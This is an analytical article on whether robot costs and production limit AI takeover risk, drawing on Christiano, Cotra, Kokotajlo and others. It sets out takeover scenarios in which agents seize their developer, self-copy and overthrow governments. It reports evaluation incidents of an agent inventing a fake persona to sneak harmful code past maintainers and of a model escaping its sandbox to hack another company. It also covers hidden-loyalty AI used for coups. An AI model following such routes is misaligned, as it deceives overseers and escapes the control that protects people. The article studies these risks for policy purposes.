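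AI's dependence on people would probably fade gradually. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently sustain the world's AI systems. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI could get by with a small group of people it had coerced or won over. Lee doubts the number could fall that far, because the remaining jobs are scattered. Even if a robot could do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would still have to be there to do the rest.

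*KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, an interactive model on the web, puts the dependence into equations. One of them describes the growth of machine industry that needs no people:

dM/dt = r · C · S · (1 − M) − δ · M

M is the size of this industry on a scale from 0 to 1, r is the rate at which AI can build it, and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. C is the computing power available to the AI, and S is the industrial support it gets from people or machines. If C and S both stay at 1, growth stops when M reaches r/(r + δ). That limit is 0.75 when r is three times δ, and 0.5 when the two rates are equal. In the second case, the AI would never become independent if M had to reach 0.6 for the machines to support themselves.

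If the AI disrupts human industry too early, S falls, then C falls, and new machines are built more slowly. A steep fall in robot costs would raise r, which shortens the period in which the AI could not attack people without destroying itself. But r also depends on chip factories, mines and power stations, and the model's values are only illustrative.

### Takeover without robots

The main reply is that an AI could take control without replacing anyone, by using software, persuasion or hired workers. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, gave the most prominent recent warning of such a takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" in a Toronto lecture in November 2026. He considers a takeover "something like a coin flip" if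 development continues as fast as possible.

Christiano defines takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. AI could take over in this sense while still needing people. Cotra likewise thinks AI could firmly control the world while people still did essential physical work.

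Christiano expects the danger to come from a rapid improvement in AI software. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate of about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and a takeover risk over that year closer to 10% than to 1%. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises Christiano's scenario without mentioning robots. In it, a group of AI agents gains control of the company that built them and copies itself elsewhere, and billions of copies then take over internet infrastructure and overthrow the government.

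AI agents have already shown a few of the behaviours they would need to overthrow a government. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a safety evaluation in which an agent tried to get harmful code past a software project's maintainers and invented a second persona to vouch for it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80,000 Hours) describes a model that broke out of its test environment and hacked another company. These incidents show deception and hacking, but overthrowing a government would be much harder than fooling software maintainers.

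The AI could also direct people to do physical work, as in the first stage of Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion. Kokotajlo said in an 80,000 Hours interview that superintelligent AI might direct unskilled construction workers before robots were ready. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people, but hopes that people would not put up with it.

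In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026) disputes that AI could turn control of computers into armed force. Steckler, a former US company commander, was responsible for about $400 million of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with control of the whole internet and power grid. Soldiers guard and operate most weapons, which are generally not connected to the internet, and today's military drones still need people to launch them. The armed forces also change slowly, and used 1970s floppy disks in their nuclear command systems until 2019.

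This is good evidence that AI could not soon seize the existing arsenal. It is weaker evidence against persuasion or blackmail, which Steckler also lists as a possible route, because people would then still operate the weapons. An AI that built its own arsenal would need factories, so cheap robots would help this route most.

### Robots in 2029

Christiano's three years end in November 2029. The table shows how many humanoids manufacturers could have built by the end of that year. The first row uses IDC's growth rate, and the other two assume steady growth from 200,000 humanoids in 2027 to the levels that Denain and Rivière consider possible for 2030 after a surge in demand. The last two columns assume that each robot works around the clock, so a robot working at full human speed would replace about four workers.

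| Growth path | Humanoids built in 2029 | Total built by the end of 2029 | Workers replaced at full human speed | Workers replaced at a third of that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC's 95% a year | 260,000 | 0.5 million | 2 million | 0.7 million |
| 3 million a year in 2030 | 1.2 million | 2 million | 8 million | 2.6 million |
| 10 million a year in 2030 | 2.7 million | 3.7 million | 15 million | 5 million |

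Rivière and Denain found that humanoid robots typically work at a third of human speed at best. At that speed, even the robots on the fastest path would do the work of far fewer than the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess. The figures are also generous, because they include worn-out robots and robots that work as entertainers. Most of the robots would be in China, so an AI that escaped from an American company would first have to gain control of them.

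At full human speed, 15 million robot workers would no longer clearly be too few, although they would also have to be in the right places with the right skills. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Kaveh (2026) makes a related objection to the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a superintelligence builds its own industry and kills humanity by 2030. Kaveh argues that moving the materials for a machine civilisation around the world would take far longer than the scenario allows, and that an AI could not prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing.

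If Christiano is right about the dates, AI would probably take over while it still depended on people. Slow progress in robotics would then do little to prevent a takeover, but it might affect what happened afterwards, because the AI would need many people alive and working. Even so, Christiano thinks many people would probably die during a takeover or soon after.

Robots matter more if AI develops more slowly. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which leaves time for factories to build many millions of robots before AI could operate without people.

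The slope of the cost curve makes little difference before 2030, because an AI or a government in a hurry would buy robots as readily at $35,000 as at $18,000, and the supply of factories and reducers would limit production before price did. The slope matters more in the 2030s. If robots build robots and the first doubling takes a year, their number grows a thousandfold about three years sooner at a 20% learning rate than at 7%. A steep curve could therefore bring self-sufficient AI forward by about three years, unless software or repairs held it back.

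### A national lead in robots

Binder argues that automated factories could increase a country's military power, since armies need weapons and an automated economy could make them without workers. A small country with automated industry could then field more firepower than a much more populous country without it. If output doubled every year, a country that started two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival. The lead would be smaller if people consumed much of the output. In Binder's model, an economy that reinvests only half its output doubles every 20 months, so a country with a two-year head start would produce 2.3 times as much as its rival.

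Greater output would not guarantee better technology or military victory. The United States has a far larger economy than Taiwan but still relies on Taiwanese factories for its most advanced chips. Nuclear weapons also limit what a bigger conventional arsenal can achieve, because a rival that can retaliate with them does not need an equally large arsenal.

A steeper cost curve would give the leading producer a larger advantage. Chinese firms made 97% of recent humanoid shipments. If they had also built 97% of all humanoids to date, they would have made about 32 times as many as everyone else combined, which is five more doublings of cumulative production. If foreign makers gained nothing from that experience, Chinese unit costs would be 30% lower than theirs at a 7% learning rate and 67% lower at 20%. In practice, foreign makers buy Chinese parts, so they share some of the benefit.

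Cheap humanoids are a small part of military power. Robots are a tiny share of output in Binder's model, so the country with the most power stations, machine tools and chip factories would have a larger advantage than the one with the cheapest robots.

Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether authoritarian states have a structural advantage, and whether they could lose the race to build general AI but win the one for industrial dominance. One possible advantage is that they can hold down consumption to reinvest more. At Binder's growth rates, an economy grows 32-fold in five years if it reinvests everything and eightfold if it reinvests half. An authoritarian state can also order firms to adopt robots, as China did with state-owned companies in June 2026.

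The historical evidence is mixed on whether authoritarian states have an advantage in redirecting industry. American tank output grew much faster than Soviet output in the Second World War, so a democracy can redirect its industry when it feels threatened. The poor return on China's shipbuilding subsidies shows how much a state can waste when it chooses where to invest. Better AI planning might reduce that waste. However, a reader of Davidson and MacAskill's discussion argued that AI might do the calculations that markets do but would find it harder to learn what people want, which prices also reveal. An authoritarian advantage remains plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

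### Governments that need fewer citizens

Robots could also shift power within a country, from citizens to the government. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live on oil money can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo similarly warns that governments have less reason to care about people who are "just mouths to feed".

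Oil wealth does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, because its institutions were strong enough to control the money. The effect of robots may similarly depend on who owns them and what rights people have when their labour loses its value. Binder also says the outcome is not inevitable, and that an automated economy could give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American within a decade or so.

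The cost curve affects how long people have to settle these questions. If costs fall slowly as production grows, makers would have to build tens of millions of humanoids before Chinese factories could afford them, so workers would keep their economic leverage for longer. Better software could still shorten that time by letting each robot do more.

A coup could happen before robots become cheap. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a few company executives or officials could gain exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Someone could also give military AI a secret loyalty that testing would be unlikely to reveal, and researchers have already built small demonstrations of AI that hides its true goals. Robots with a secret loyalty would obey an order to fire on citizens, which human soldiers can refuse.

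The parts for ten thousand humanoids would cost $500 million at $50,000 per robot. A large government could easily afford that, and armed drones would be cheaper still. A faster fall in robot costs would therefore do little to make a coup more likely, and access to the AI and control over its orders matter much more.

### Hacking, accidents, weapons and jobs

Networked robots already have security flaws. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a weakness in several Unitree humanoids and four-legged robots that let a nearby attacker take control of one robot and use it to infect others. Unitree said soon afterwards it had completed most of the fixes. A compromised robot can do more damage than a compromised laptop because it has cameras and can move.

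American politicians worry mainly about deliberate misuse by China. *US Slams Door On Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Spying Threats* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that regulators justified the July import ban by citing the risks of espionage and blackouts. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the military from using Chinese robots. According to Chan, China accused the United States of protectionism. The Unitree flaw shows that the robots can be vulnerable, but it is not evidence that China has used them for sabotage. Careless engineering could cause the same problem in an American robot.

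Accidents have been less serious so far, partly because few humanoids work close to people. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at Figure, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him for warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

Robots could also hurt people by doing what someone asked. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry coffee and make beds, and someone asks for a bath that is "nice and toasty". A safe robot would have to know what temperature scalds an old person's skin. Robots would also make ordinary errors. A robot that does 100 tasks a day and fails at one in a thousand makes a mistake every ten days on average, and a million such robots make 100,000 mistakes a day. Most would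 be harmless, but if costs fell quickly, more robots would be in homes sooner and there would be more accidents.

Armies already use robots, but few are humanoid. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers with only drones and ground robots, and Ukraine makes millions of small drones a year. Some flying drones cost a few hundred dollars even without cheaper actuators, so the learning curve for humanoids has little effect on how armies use robots today. It could matter later for jobs that still need people, such as loading, repair and launching drones.

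Humanoids have had little effect on jobs so far. If makers build half a million by the end of 2029 and the share working in factories and warehouses stays at its early 2026 level of 18%, about 93,000 will work there. At the speed Aitu's chief executive reported, with three shifts a day, they would replace roughly 55,000 to 85,000 workers worldwide. Simpler machines may displace many more. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that internal Amazon documents projected that robots could let the company avoid hiring more than 600,000 people in the United States by 2033. Amazon said the documents gave an incomplete picture.

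The cost curve matters more for job losses than for any other near-term harm. Assuming the robots could do the work, factories in low-wage countries could start replacing workers around 2030 if costs fall quickly, but only years later if they fall slowly.

### Policies and warning time

RAND, an American policy research organisation, thinks the most effective measures are to design robots for safety from the start, favour specialised machines, require set levels of security and ban combinations of capabilities that pose excessive risks. It also warns that nearly all, and perhaps all, broad restrictions on civilian robots would harm a country's competitiveness.

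Specialisation would limit what a hacker or a misbehaving AI could do with a robot. A machine that can only move crates is of little use for repairing a power station. A policy of specialisation would cost more if the learning curve were steep. If makers replaced one general design with ten specialised ones that shared no parts and split the same total sales equally, each design would have 3.3 fewer doublings of cumulative production. Its unit cost would then be 27% higher at a 7% learning rate, but more than twice as high at 20%. Using the same actuators across designs would reduce this increase. Lee expects firms to choose specialised robots for most tasks anyway, because they are cheaper and easier to repair.

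The security debate in Congress has centred on where robots come from. IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026) reports on a hearing about the GUARD Act, which would keep Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots out of critical infrastructure. Michael Robbins, head of a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles, told the hearing that China was repeating the strategy it had used to dominate the drone market. The bill would reduce the risk of state sabotage, but hospitals and power companies would also need rules that require every supplier to fix flaws promptly and let operators switch robots off without the maker's servers. China's planned standards for humanoids could cover some of this, and buyers in other countries could demand the same.

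Governments could also monitor the parts that limit production. Building the 3.7 million humanoids in the fastest path to 2029 would take about 80 million precision reducers, nearly five times what the world makes in a year. That expansion would be hard to hide from the suppliers of reducers, grinding machines and magnets. But governments could not tell from parts counts who controls the robots, and designers can avoid precision reducers by switching to simpler gearboxes.

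Cotra would rather measure AI's dependence on people directly, by mapping the AI supply chain and counting how many people it needs over time. Cotra and Lee both want to track how many humanoids there are and how much they can do. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of robots, even mediocre ones, as a sign that self-sufficient AI could come much sooner than expected.

If robot production grew slowly, governments would have more time to act on warning signs. A shallow learning curve, in which costs fall slowly as output rises, could add about three years, and factory construction and parts shortages could add more. The extra time would help governments deal with mass unemployment, robot armies and an AI that no longer needed people. It would help much less against the takeover Christiano describes, which could happen inside data centres while humanoid robots were still rare.

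Some of the delay could also disappear suddenly. If software is holding robots back, as Cotra suspects, an update could make every compatible machine already in use far more capable, including those that firms bought for shows and research. Cotra also expects a period in which AI and robots do most of the work and nobody can tell whether the remaining people are replaceable. A government that started counting robots only then would have little warning left.
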